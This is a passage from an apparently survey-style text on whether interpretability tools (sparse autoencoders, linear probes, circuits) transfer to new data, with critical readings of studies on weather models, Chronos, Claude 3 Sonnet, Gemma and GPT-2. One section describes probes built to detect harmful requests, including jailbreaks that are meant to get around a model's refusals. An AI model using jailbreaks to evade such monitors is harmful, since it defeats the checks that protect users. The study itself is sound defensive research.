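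MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on the activations of GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, and searched for features that detect tropical cyclones. The best feature reached an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. They then tested steering with this feature by changing its strength by up to 50% in either direction at every step of ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida.

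The storm's strength rose and fell with the feature's. Most of the altered storms followed roughly the original path and weakened over land. For intermediate changes, wind speed and air pressure also stayed in the balance that physics requires around a storm's eye. This is better evidence than stronger wind alone, because a direction that only increased wind speed would upset the balance. The feature itself may still not contain this relationship, since later layers could restore the balance, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge. At the largest increase, 50%, the storm grew unphysically, without limit.

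MacMillan and Ouellette also trained SAEs on a GraphCast with random weights. Those features also varied with the time of day and the season, because the weather data does, so a seasonal pattern is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. One feature in the trained model follows Arctic sea ice, which GraphCast never receives as an input, but many other things in the atmosphere also have a yearly cycle. MacMillan and Ouellette describe this result as only a correlation.

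Rescaling a single feature may be the wrong intervention for an oscillation. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, studied a network that simulates the wake behind a cylinder, where vortices form at regular intervals. Such networks can produce the right vortices at slightly the wrong times. Scaling, shifting or clamping individual features either had no effect or made the predictions worse, sometimes catastrophically.

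Hu and colleagues succeeded by rotating pairs of features that together act like the cosine and sine of one oscillation. Doubling a pair with values (1, 0) gives (2, 0), which makes the oscillation larger but leaves its timing unchanged. Rotating the original pair by 30° gives (0.87, 0.5), which changes the timing but not the size. Rotation reduced the error by 26.1% with SAE features, 16.0% with principal components (the directions of greatest variation) and 4.1% with the raw activations. Because the useful unit here is the pair, a failed test on one feature may only mean that the researcher changed half of it.

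### When rescaling removes the magnitude

Chronos is a family of forecasting models with the architecture of a language model. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) describes how the models normalise the values in a time series and assign each one to one of 4,096 bins, which serve as tokens. If they compute the scale for normalisation from the series itself, multiplying the whole series by a constant does not change the model's input.

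Suppose the rule is to divide each value by the average size of the values. The series 10, 20, 30 has an average of 20 and becomes 0.5, 1, 1.5. A series 100 times larger, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, has an average of 2,000 and becomes the same values. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would also turn both series into −1.22, 0, 1.22. The model passes this magnitude test by construction, because every feature has the same activation for both series and the forecast grows exactly 100-fold when the software reverses the scaling.

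Normalisation with fixed constants, which Liao and Cao used for Poseidon, preserves changes in overall scale. Dividing the series 1000, 2000, 3000 by a fixed 20 gives 50, 100, 150, so the model receives unfamiliar values. Even when each series is divided by its own average, researchers can test relative magnitude by enlarging only part of a series. The series 10, 20, 300 has an average of 110 and becomes 0.09, 0.18, 2.73, which the model can distinguish from the original.

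Mishra tested whether removing individual SAE features from Chronos-T5-Large makes its forecasts worse. The study made 392 removals, 64 at each of three encoder layers and another 200 in a longer run at the last of those layers. All 392 increased the forecast error, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature is causally relevant.

This conclusion is too strong for the last layer. To remove a feature, Mishra replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the replacement can add error by itself, and Mishra does not report the error with no feature removed. In the longer of the runs, the 200 single-feature removals increased the error by nearly identical amounts, with a mean of 2.37 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Yet removing the features cumulatively barely changed the error, which started at 3.59 and ended at 3.58.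 If each feature mattered separately, removing 200 should increase the error more than removing one. The shared increase therefore appears to come from using the SAE's reconstruction.

The results from the middle layer are more convincing. The median increase there was 1.26 and the largest was 38.61, and an increase shared by all directions cannot explain that spread. A few directions in that layer seem to matter a great deal for forecasts on ETT, the electricity-transformer benchmark that Mishra used.

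It is less clear what those directions represent. Mishra labelled features by their responses to synthetic series with known trends and jumps, and many labelled features in the middle layer responded to sudden changes in level. From the layer's importance and its most common labels, Mishra infers that Chronos relies on detecting such changes, but does not show that the features with the largest effects are the ones that detect them.

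### Beyond the training range

Researchers who simulate a physical system can choose larger energies or faster flows than those in the training data, and they know exactly how far beyond it they have gone. The experiments in this section mostly changed things other than magnitude.

| Study | What the experiment changed | Larger parameters or amplitudes? |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | the small datasets used for transfer | no; it tests transfer to new functions |
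| Liu and colleagues | coordinates, noise and attention window | no; the simulated orbits share one range |
| Liao and Cao | the energy reading; a misleading shortcut | no; only the shortcut test is out of distribution |
| Patil and colleagues | the strength of individual features | no; held-out points come from the same grid |
| Rosenfeld and Sonnewald | viscosity and mixing | no; they chose a dataset that Walrus had trained on |
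| MacMillan and Ouellette | the strength of a cyclone feature | only inside the model; the starting weather was real |
| Hu and colleagues | the timing of an oscillation | no; the target was the network's own flow, shifted in time |
| Mishra | the presence of individual features | no; all removals used ETT data |

Testing with larger amplitudes could show whether a direction tracks the pendulum's potential energy or only a small-angle approximation of it. The potential energy is proportional to 1 − cos θ, which for small swings is close to θ²/2, with θ in radians. At 30° the two values are 0.134 and 0.137, so if a network has been given only swings of up to 30°, a direction that tracks θ²/2 will look almost the same as one that tracks potential energy. At 60° the values are 0.50 and 0.55, and at 150° they are 1.87 and 3.43.

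Testing at 60° first would be better, because the network might fail completely at 150° and leave nothing to interpret. If the reading followed the true energy at 60°, researchers could repeat the replacement experiment there to find out whether the network uses it.

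## Probes and sparse autoencoders on new kinds of data

Researchers can find a feature in a language model on one kind of data and look for it on another, even though they can't check it against a known quantity such as a pendulum's energy. They fit a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the first dataset, freeze it, and apply it to the second. If the model represents a concept the same way everywhere, the frozen probe or SAE should still detect it.

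Failures are harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher fits a probe for French on newspaper articles, and it then labels every text message English. This could happen for several reasons.

- The direction may still work while the cut-off doesn't. If French articles score 5 to 6 and English ones 1 to 2, a sensible cut-off is 3.5. If French messages score 2 to 3 and English ones −1 to 0, the probe labels them all English, although its direction separates the languages perfectly.
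- The probe may have relied on something else that set the French articles apart, such as one newspaper's style.
- The model may represent French differently in text messages, or not at all.

Researchers can check the cut-off by computing AUROC, the ranking measure from the bracket experiments, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They can check whether the information is missing by fitting a new probe on the messages. If the new probe works, French is readable in the messages. If a single probe fitted on both datasets also works, a shared direction exists and the original fit missed it.

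An SAE can also fail because its dictionary has no latent for the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* found latents for only about 60% of them in its largest SAE. Concepts were more likely to have a latent if they appeared more often in the training data. The paper estimates that an SAE would need roughly a billion working latents to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

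### From text to images

The best-known successful transfer is from text to images in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the model's middle layer, using only text. The four features they examined, which responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transport infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, also activated on relevant images.

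The evidence is more thorough for text than for images. Claude 3 Opus rated how well roughly 1,000 activating passages matched the features' descriptions, and the strongest activations matched well. *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows only examples for images. The researchers also chose the four features because they were straightforward to interpret, so we can't infer from them what share of the dictionary transfers.

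Features that researchers had already named from text are unlikely to match images by coincidence. The largest SAE had about 12 million working features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token, so a typical feature is active on at most about one token in 40,000. If images activate features about as sparsely, accidental matches would be rare. Claude 3 Sonnet very probably has some directions that text and images share. The researchers call the result very preliminary but count it as a reason for optimism about interpretability outside the discovery distribution.

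The same paper reports a more discriminating transfer test on computer code. One feature activated on a misspelled variable in a Python program ("rihgt" for "right"). It also activated on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't activate on the misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It did activate on division by zero, which suggested that it responds to errors in code more broadly.

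A similar approach would strengthen the image result. Researchers could pick features at random, write their descriptions from text examples before looking at any images, and ask raters who haven't seen the descriptions what the activating images have in common. For the bridge feature, they could include other red suspension bridges. They should also exclude images with readable signs or captions, because the words "Golden Gate" in a photograph might activate the feature. To test whether the model uses the feature for images, they could remove it while the model describes a photograph of the bridge.

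It would also help to know how many bridge photographs the feature misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied the equivalent problem in text. They gave a language model passages that activated a feature in Gemma 2 2B, asked it to write similar ones, and measured how many of the new passages activated the feature. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, most activated on more than half of the new passages, but 82 activated on at most half, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. A feature whose activating examples look clear can therefore still miss much of the concept. These figures may be optimistic, since Tian and colleagues had to exclude most of the features they sampled, including rare ones.

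### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected probes that use SAE features to transfer well to new kinds of data. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of the activation and can pick up accidental differences between datasets. They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few interpretable SAE features would be less likely to do so. In 2025 they reported a test of this idea, in which probes had to detect whether a user's request had harmful intent.

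They read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless requests from another. They put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and harmless transformations that were not in the probes' training data.

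The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on new in-distribution examples and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 SAE features fitted the training data and worked on similar examples, but were distinctly worse out of distribution. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

The SAE may have contained the right information, but the researchers may have selected the wrong features. To test this, Smith and colleagues fitted linear probes to the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation. The table shows how much lower the AUROC was for these probes than for probes on the original activations.

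| SAE | Loss on familiar data | Loss out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

These probes could use all the information in the SAE's reconstruction, so poor feature selection can't explain the drop in performance. The reconstruction leaves out information that hardly matters on familiar data but matters much more on new data. The linear probe shows that the original activations still contained the information needed for the task, so at least part of the failure lies in the SAE.

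The linear probe's success doesn't show that the model has a single concept of harmful intent. Smith and colleagues point out that it may not, in which case the probe would be combining many other concepts, and even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for harmful intent. Alternatively, the model may have a simple representation of harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn. They suspect a mixture of causes, and the AUROC of 0.999 is compatible with either explanation.

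The comparison slightly favours the linear probe, because the researchers used SAE features to clean the data. A feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless dataset contained questions, a difference that the linear probe could have exploited. The researchers say their setup may be too noisy to detect differences between methods of training the SAE further. Still, the overall result agrees with a parallel study of many datasets. By their summary, that study found that SAE probes rarely won, and mainly when many labels were wrong or perhaps when data was scarce.

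### Questions without answers

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found more mixed results. They looked for features in Gemma 2 that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, selecting SAE features and fitting linear probes on 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them. On other SQuAD questions, the best SAE features were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%. They then applied both to four other datasets, with the following results at layer 31.

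| Test data | Why a question is unanswerable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | the passage lacks the fact | a few SAE features matched the linear probe |
| BoolQ | the passage belongs to a different yes/no question | SAE features did poorly |
| Equations | a variable has no given value | several SAE features and the linear probe did well |
| Celebrities | the question asks the age of someone who isn't famous | a few SAE features did well, but the linear probe did poorly |

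Linear probes trained on different samples pointed in similar directions, so unstable fitting is probably not the main reason for the uneven results. Narrow training data is another possible reason. Smith and colleagues trained on several kinds of jailbreak and transformation, which may have helped their linear probe ignore accidental patterns. When Heindrich and colleagues selected features on BoolQ instead of SQuAD, transfer was sometimes considerably worse. They measured accuracy with fixed cut-offs, so a shift in the best cut-off could also explain some of the failures.

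At layer 20, transfer from SQuAD was generally worse, but the same dictionary contained other features that worked well on BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search can miss good features that the dictionary contains. Combining more of the features selected on SQuAD improved performance on SQuAD, but did no better on the other datasets than the best single feature.

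A SQuAD question is answerable if the passage contains the answer. In the celebrity dataset, the passage never gives the person's age, so the model has to know it already. A feature that accurately represents "the passage contains the answer" should therefore fail on the celebrity questions. This failure doesn't show that the model has a general answerability feature that the search overlooked. The feature may have behaved consistently, with "answerability" being too broad a label for it.

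### New combinations of familiar factors

A probe or SAE can also fail to transfer because of how a network stores its features. In superposition, a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* examines how this affects new combinations of familiar features. Take its toy example from the first section, in which the training data pairs z₁ with z₂ and z₂ with z₃, but never z₁ with z₃. Suppose the variables lie between 0 and 1, at most two of them are active at once, and a network stores them in two dimensions as

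y = (z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₃).

A researcher wants to detect when z₁ is above 0.5. In the training data, the first coordinate equals z₁ whenever z₁ is active, and is otherwise zero or negative, so the rule "the first coordinate is above 0.5" classifies every training example correctly. But if z = (0.6, 0, 1), the activation is (−0.4, −1), and the rule fails to detect that z₁ is above 0.5.

No other linear rule can fix this. The network stores (0.6, 1, 0) at (0.6, 1) and (0.6, 0, 1) at (−0.4, −1), and z₁ is 0.6 in both. The midpoint of these activations is (0.1, 0), where the network stores (0.1, 0, 0), so z₁ is only 0.1 there. A linear rule that classifies both endpoints as "high" must also classify the midpoint as "high". The boundary z₁ = 0.5 is flat in the space of the three variables but bent in the two-dimensional activation space.

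A standard SAE encoder has a related problem, because it computes each feature with one linear function followed by a ReLU. Applying ReLU to the first coordinate recovers z₁ exactly on all the training data, but gives 0 instead of 0.6 on the new combination.

Sparse coding can recover the new combination if it has the right directions. At (−0.4, −1), the equations are z₁ − z₃ = −0.4 and z₂ − z₃ = −1. One solution is (0.6, 0, 1), and adding the same amount to all three numbers gives the others. Every other nonnegative solution has all three variables active, so the sparsest nonnegative solution is the correct one, (0.6, 0, 1). The calculation doesn't depend on which combinations appeared in training.

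In practice, researchers also have to learn the directions, and this was the larger problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports experiments on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 variables. When sparse coding used the true directions, predictions based on it were about 97% accurate on new combinations at every size. Sparse coding did not meaningfully improve on an SAE's own encoder when it used the directions the SAE had learned, because many of those directions were substantially wrong. The paper's introduction attributes part of the problem to the encoder, and the small example shows how an encoder can fail, but fixing the encoder alone was not enough.

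Sparse coding with directions learned by a classical method was 92% accurate on new combinations with up to 500 variables, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more variables, the classical method also learned poor directions and was less accurate than the linear probe.

For a million concepts with 100 active at once, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* estimates that about 920 dimensions are enough for nonlinear recovery, while linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has around 4,096 dimensions. These estimates are rough because they set unknown constants in the formulas to 1, but they show how a network could store a concept as a direction that no linear probe can read reliably.

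An SAE's failure on a new combination is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the features. In these simulations, the features were always present and sparse coding could recover them. But the researchers put them there, so the simulations can't show that any particular SAE failure on a language model has the same cause. The linear probe for harmful intent worked almost perfectly on new data, which suggests that superposition was not a serious obstacle in that case.

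The tests on real language models in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* use familiar kinds of data, so they don't establish how the methods compare on new kinds. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. According to the paper, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts, as a comparable test would require.

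### Longer and stranger text

Researchers can test an SAE on new activations without concept labels by measuring its reconstruction error and counting its active features. In early tests on GPT-2 small, the SAEs had been trained on passages of 128 tokens, so later positions were new to them but familiar to the model, which handles 1,024 tokens. Past position 128, reconstruction error and the number of active features rose sharply, especially in the early layers. Putting the reconstructions back into the model also made its predictions worse. Unusually large activations don't explain the failure, because the activations at later positions were, if anything, slightly smaller.

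Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, count active features to measure how unusual an input is for the model. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple children's stories without typos, and an SAE on each layer's activations. They then added one typo to a growing share of the words. When every word had a typo, the number of distinct features active at some point in the text rose by nearly 30% at layer 6. They interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers from unfamiliar input.

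The number of distinct features could also rise without any spurious concepts, because typos make the text more varied. A clean story repeats many words, and each repetition can activate the same features. Typos can turn a repeated "the" into "tge" in one place and "thr" in another. Comparing the misspelled stories with clean text that has an equally varied vocabulary would help to test this explanation.

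The extra features could also come from the SAE, which was not trained on typos either. If it has no suitable direction for a misspelled word, it may have to approximate the activation with several unsuitable ones. Researchers could test this by training a second SAE on activations that include typos. If the extra features disappeared, they would probably reflect gaps in the first SAE's dictionary more than confusion in the model.

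Suresh and colleagues found a similar rise in Llama 3.1 8B. Typos in 5% of the words also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 66.7% to 51.0%. The cause of the extra features is less clear than in the toy model, which read text one character at a time so that typos wouldn't change how it was divided into tokens. Llama's tokenizer can split a misspelled word into more tokens, which gives additional features a chance to activate.

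Their "energy score" combines reconstruction error with the strength and rarity of the active features:

‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

Here x is the activation, Dz is its reconstruction, s is the median reconstruction error in training, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active in training. A feature with strength 1 adds about 4.6 to the score if it is active 1% of the time and 2.2 if it is active 10% of the time. The score can flag an unusual input even if none of the features is a basic unit of the model, but it doesn't show whether the model or the SAE is handling the input poorly.

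*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) looks at which features activate instead of how many. Its SAEs for image classifiers keep a fixed number of features active, so the count can't rise. The method compares each image's features with the average for the class the model predicted. On a vision transformer, it detected images from unfamiliar categories with an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best alternative tested. On an older type of network, the advantage almost disappeared (0.896 against 0.893).

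They also named the features automatically, using familiar images. The names of the active features fitted familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so a name that accurately describes a feature on the data used to discover it may be misleading on other data.

### Other seeds and other dictionary sizes

A feature that transfers well may still not be unique, since another SAE might divide the same activations differently. A larger dictionary can split existing features or add missing ones. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also found earthquake features in the larger dictionaries with no counterpart in the smallest.

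Testing these features on images wouldn't show which level of detail is right. The single San Francisco feature might respond to photographs of the city and the eleven narrower ones to photographs of its different parts, in which case all twelve would pass the test. The narrower features aren't necessarily more basic either, since Leask and colleagues found composite features in larger SAEs.

Dictionary size can also change the result of a transfer test. Tian and colleagues found that the features of wider SAEs activated less reliably on similar text, on average. One known cause of missed activations is absorption, where a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a "mathematics" feature may not activate on algebra once the dictionary has an "algebra" feature. A researcher who tested only the mathematics feature on algebra textbooks might wrongly conclude that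 the model doesn't treat algebra as mathematics.

Often, fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when it is retrained with a different random seed. Suresh and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose on this instability, but reply that individual features may vary while the subspace they span stays consistent.

A subspace that is consistent across seeds is a weak form of agreement if it is the span of the whole dictionary. The toy SAE has 4,096 directions in a 512-dimensional space, and any 512 linearly independent directions span that space. Two dictionaries of random directions would almost certainly span it too. Comparing small groups of features would be more informative, for example by testing whether the features for the days of the week span the same few dimensions under every seed.

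The reply works better as a defence of their own method, since counting active features doesn't require any single feature to be unique. They repeated the toy experiment with 50 random sets of typos and found little variation. Repeating it with SAEs trained with different seeds would show whether the 30% rise holds when the features change.

Instability doesn't prove that the model has no unique set of features either. Suppose a model has 20,000 features and each SAE finds a random 10,000 of them. Two SAEs would then share only about half their features, even though every feature was real. The missing London boroughs show that SAEs can be incomplete in this way. Researchers could test this explanation by pooling features from more and more seeds. The number of distinct features should eventually level off if the SAEs are sampling from a fixed set, but keep rising if each one divides the activations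 in its own way.

### Features in random networks

An SAE can also find interpretable features in an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this problem. To compute these metrics, one language model typically writes a description of a feature, and another uses the description to predict where the feature activates. If random networks score as well as trained ones, a high score is not evidence that training produced the feature.

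Suppose a network assigns a random vector to every word and does nothing else. An SAE could still find a latent that activates exactly on "watermelon", and a language model would describe it perfectly. The feature is real in the sense that the word reliably produces it, but its structure comes from the text. The seasonal features of the untrained weather model arose in the same way.

Average interpretability scores can be misleading even for trained networks. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme SAE in which most latents detect particular pairs of words, while a few uninterpretable ones do all the reconstruction. Its average score would be high, although the interpretable latents explain almost nothing. Smith and colleagues recommend also computing the average with each latent weighted by how often it is active.

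The random-network result mainly casts doubt on these scores, and other evidence for SAE features may still hold. When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. A random network can't produce coherent text about a bridge, whichever feature researchers amplify.

Some transfer tests also distinguish trained networks from random ones. A "watermelon" latent from a random network would still transfer from news articles to recipes, because both use the same word. But there is no reason to expect it to respond to the Russian word for watermelon or to a photograph of one. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages, even after the researchers removed English text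 in parentheses. To show that a feature reflects something the model learned, researchers therefore need new data that shares the concept but not the words.

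## Circuits and causal variables on new prompts

Like probes and SAEs, circuits can fail on new kinds of data. Researchers often find a circuit using just one sentence template. They can then test it on prompts that pose the same task differently.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in 2023. The proposed algorithm, as summarised by Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, finds all the names so far, removes any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the name that remains. Several kinds of attention head carry out these steps.

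- Duplicate-token heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word. Induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads, provide similar information by another route.
- S-inhibition heads bring this information to the end of the prompt and direct attention away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Nainani and colleagues computed the circuit's faithfulness by comparing how strongly the circuit and the full model favour "Mary" over "John". They measured this preference by the logit difference, which is the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The full model's logit difference averaged 3.484 on the original kind of prompt, or odds of about 33 to 1. When they replaced the activations on all paths outside the circuit with averages, it fell to 3.119, so the circuit's faithfulness was 3.119 / 3.484, or about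 0.895.

Some studies also subtract a baseline. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compute

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with the circuit disabled too. If G, C and ∅ score 3, 2 and 1, the faithfulness is 0.5, whereas the simple ratio would be 0.67.

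Both versions average over a set of prompts, so their values depend on which prompts are chosen. Suppose the model scores 4 on every prompt, while the circuit scores 2 on half of them and 6 on the rest. The averages are equal, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1 even though it doesn't match the model on any prompt. A faithfulness score above 1 is also a bad sign, because it means the circuit does the task better than the model it describes.

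### When both names occur twice

Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on prompts where the algorithm should fail. In one variant, they inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice and the algorithm removes both. In another, Mary occurs three times.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
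| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

GPT-2 small still favoured the right name, by about 8 to 1 in the first variant and 3 to 1 in the second. The circuit favoured it much more strongly than the model did.

The cause is the way researchers isolate a circuit. Only "John" occurs twice in the original prompts, so the circuit has paths to the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but none from a second "Mary". On the new prompts, isolating the circuit blocks the second "Mary", so the heads detect only the repeated "John". The circuit then suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after their label for the second occurrence of the subject. The circuit passes the test almost by construction, because the researchers' choice of paths determines which name it suppresses. One S-inhibition head attends about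 equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the isolated circuit.

They then looked for circuits that describe the full model on the new prompts. These contained all 26 components and 110 connections of the original circuit, plus 10 connections from the second "Mary" and, in the other variant, 10 more from the third. The added connections help suppress "Mary", which makes the circuits worse at the task but closer to the full model. Their faithfulness was about 0.77 and 0.78.

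The components therefore carried over to the new prompts, but the published algorithm did not. A model that detects two repeated names needs a way to select which one to suppress, and the algorithm doesn't provide it. Nainani and colleagues explain part of how GPT-2 small makes this selection and leave the rest to later work. The model does better when the recipient's name comes first, and one previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name comes first. Two of the S-inhibition heads also strongly favour "John" in the full model.

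### Several mechanisms or several circuits?

Automatic methods let researchers compare many circuits. Rai and colleagues mainly used one that estimates how much each connection affects the answer, averages the estimates over a set of prompts, and keeps the connections with the highest averages.

They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Variants of a task share the same rule but differ in wording, complexity or subject matter. For each variant they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections, then tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a test as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise. The table combines the results from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

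| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A box prompt might be "The coin is in box A, the map is in box B. Box B contains the", with "map" as the answer. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Rai and colleagues take results like this as evidence that models use different mechanisms for different versions of one task.

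They also showed that high faithfulness doesn't imply a single mechanism. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, doing at least as well as the separate circuits. Nearly all of its connections were also in at least one of those circuits. A researcher who had only the mixed circuit might have described two mechanisms as one.

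*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns of the opposite mistake. In its main task, copying, each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to supply the target. The study varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control mixture. It extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

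In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385, so repeating the search changed the circuit almost as much as changing the words did. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of specialisation.

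The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. Adding the connections that appeared in the circuits for only one band to the core shared by all the bands raised the largest model's accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the others. In the four larger models, copying the internal state at the last position from a run on one band into a run on another switched the output to the first run's target at least 94% of the time.

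The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In Rai and colleagues' study, continuing a repeated sequence is the task most like copying, and its circuits transferred both ways in all nine comparisons. Finding objects in boxes accounts for 101 of their 136 comparisons, and earlier work they cite had already found three interacting mechanisms for that task. A model could easily have one mechanism for copying and several for finding objects in boxes.

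The 86 one-way results are the hardest to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. But one-way transfer can also occur without separate mechanisms. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, compared with 71.7% in the other direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Size can't explain Rai and colleagues' results, because their circuits all contain the same share of connections. However, a circuit can misrepresent a model merely because it lacks a few input connections, as the indirect-object circuit shows.

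The overlap between two circuits doesn't help much in predicting whether they transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer. The transfer criterion also misses some failures because it counts only shortfalls. The original indirect-object circuit misdescribes the model on prompts with two repeated names, but it would pass there because its score of 1.285 is higher than the new circuit's 0.77.

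Three further tests would help to decide between the readings.

- Researchers could repeat the search on fresh prompts from the same variant. Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling their test prompts, which doesn't measure how much the circuit changes when the search is repeated.
- They could remove the connections found for only one variant. If the variants use separate mechanisms, this should mainly harm the variant in question.
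- They could copy internal states between variants. If the model continues correctly from a state copied from another variant, the two variants share at least that stage of the computation.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran tests of this kind on copying. As a control, it applied its method to small transformers that use different components for two different rules, and the method detected the difference. It did not test for specialisation by token position or among the features inside a component. A good next step would be to run such tests on the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction, because they are the strongest candidates for separate mechanisms.

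### What a certified circuit guarantees

If repeating the search changes the circuit, one response is to keep only the parts that stay the same. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a mathematical guarantee. The procedure deletes random examples from the discovery data, runs an existing circuit-discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component goes into the circuit only if nearly all the runs select it. Components that nearly all the runs reject are left out, as are those on which the procedure makes no decision because the results are mixed.

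In the image experiments, each run deletes each of 50 photographs with probability 0.6, and a component needs more than 95% of the votes. Replacing one photograph doesn't affect the runs that delete it, which are 60% of the runs on average. At most 40% of the votes can change, so the component keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. Replacing two photographs could change 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the votes, so the majority would no longer be certain.

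In general, the guarantee covers

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits, where τ is the required share of votes and p is the deletion probability. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, because the procedure estimates the vote shares from a sample of runs.

The theorem states that the certified decision stays the same after these edits, but the proof shows only that the majority stays the same. If a component's share fell from 96% to 56%, it would still have a majority, but a new run of the procedure would exclude it because the threshold is 95%.

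For language tasks, the guarantee covers up to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. Reaching that number requires a deletion probability of 0.99, so each run uses only one prompt on average.

This guarantee is much narrower than generalisation to any new input. It covers small changes to the data used to find the circuit, and does not cover how faithful the circuit is on test inputs. If every photograph of a crocodile also shows water, the components that respond to water may be stable under those changes and so be certified. The guarantee covers only one edit, so it would not apply if all 50 photographs were replaced with drawings.

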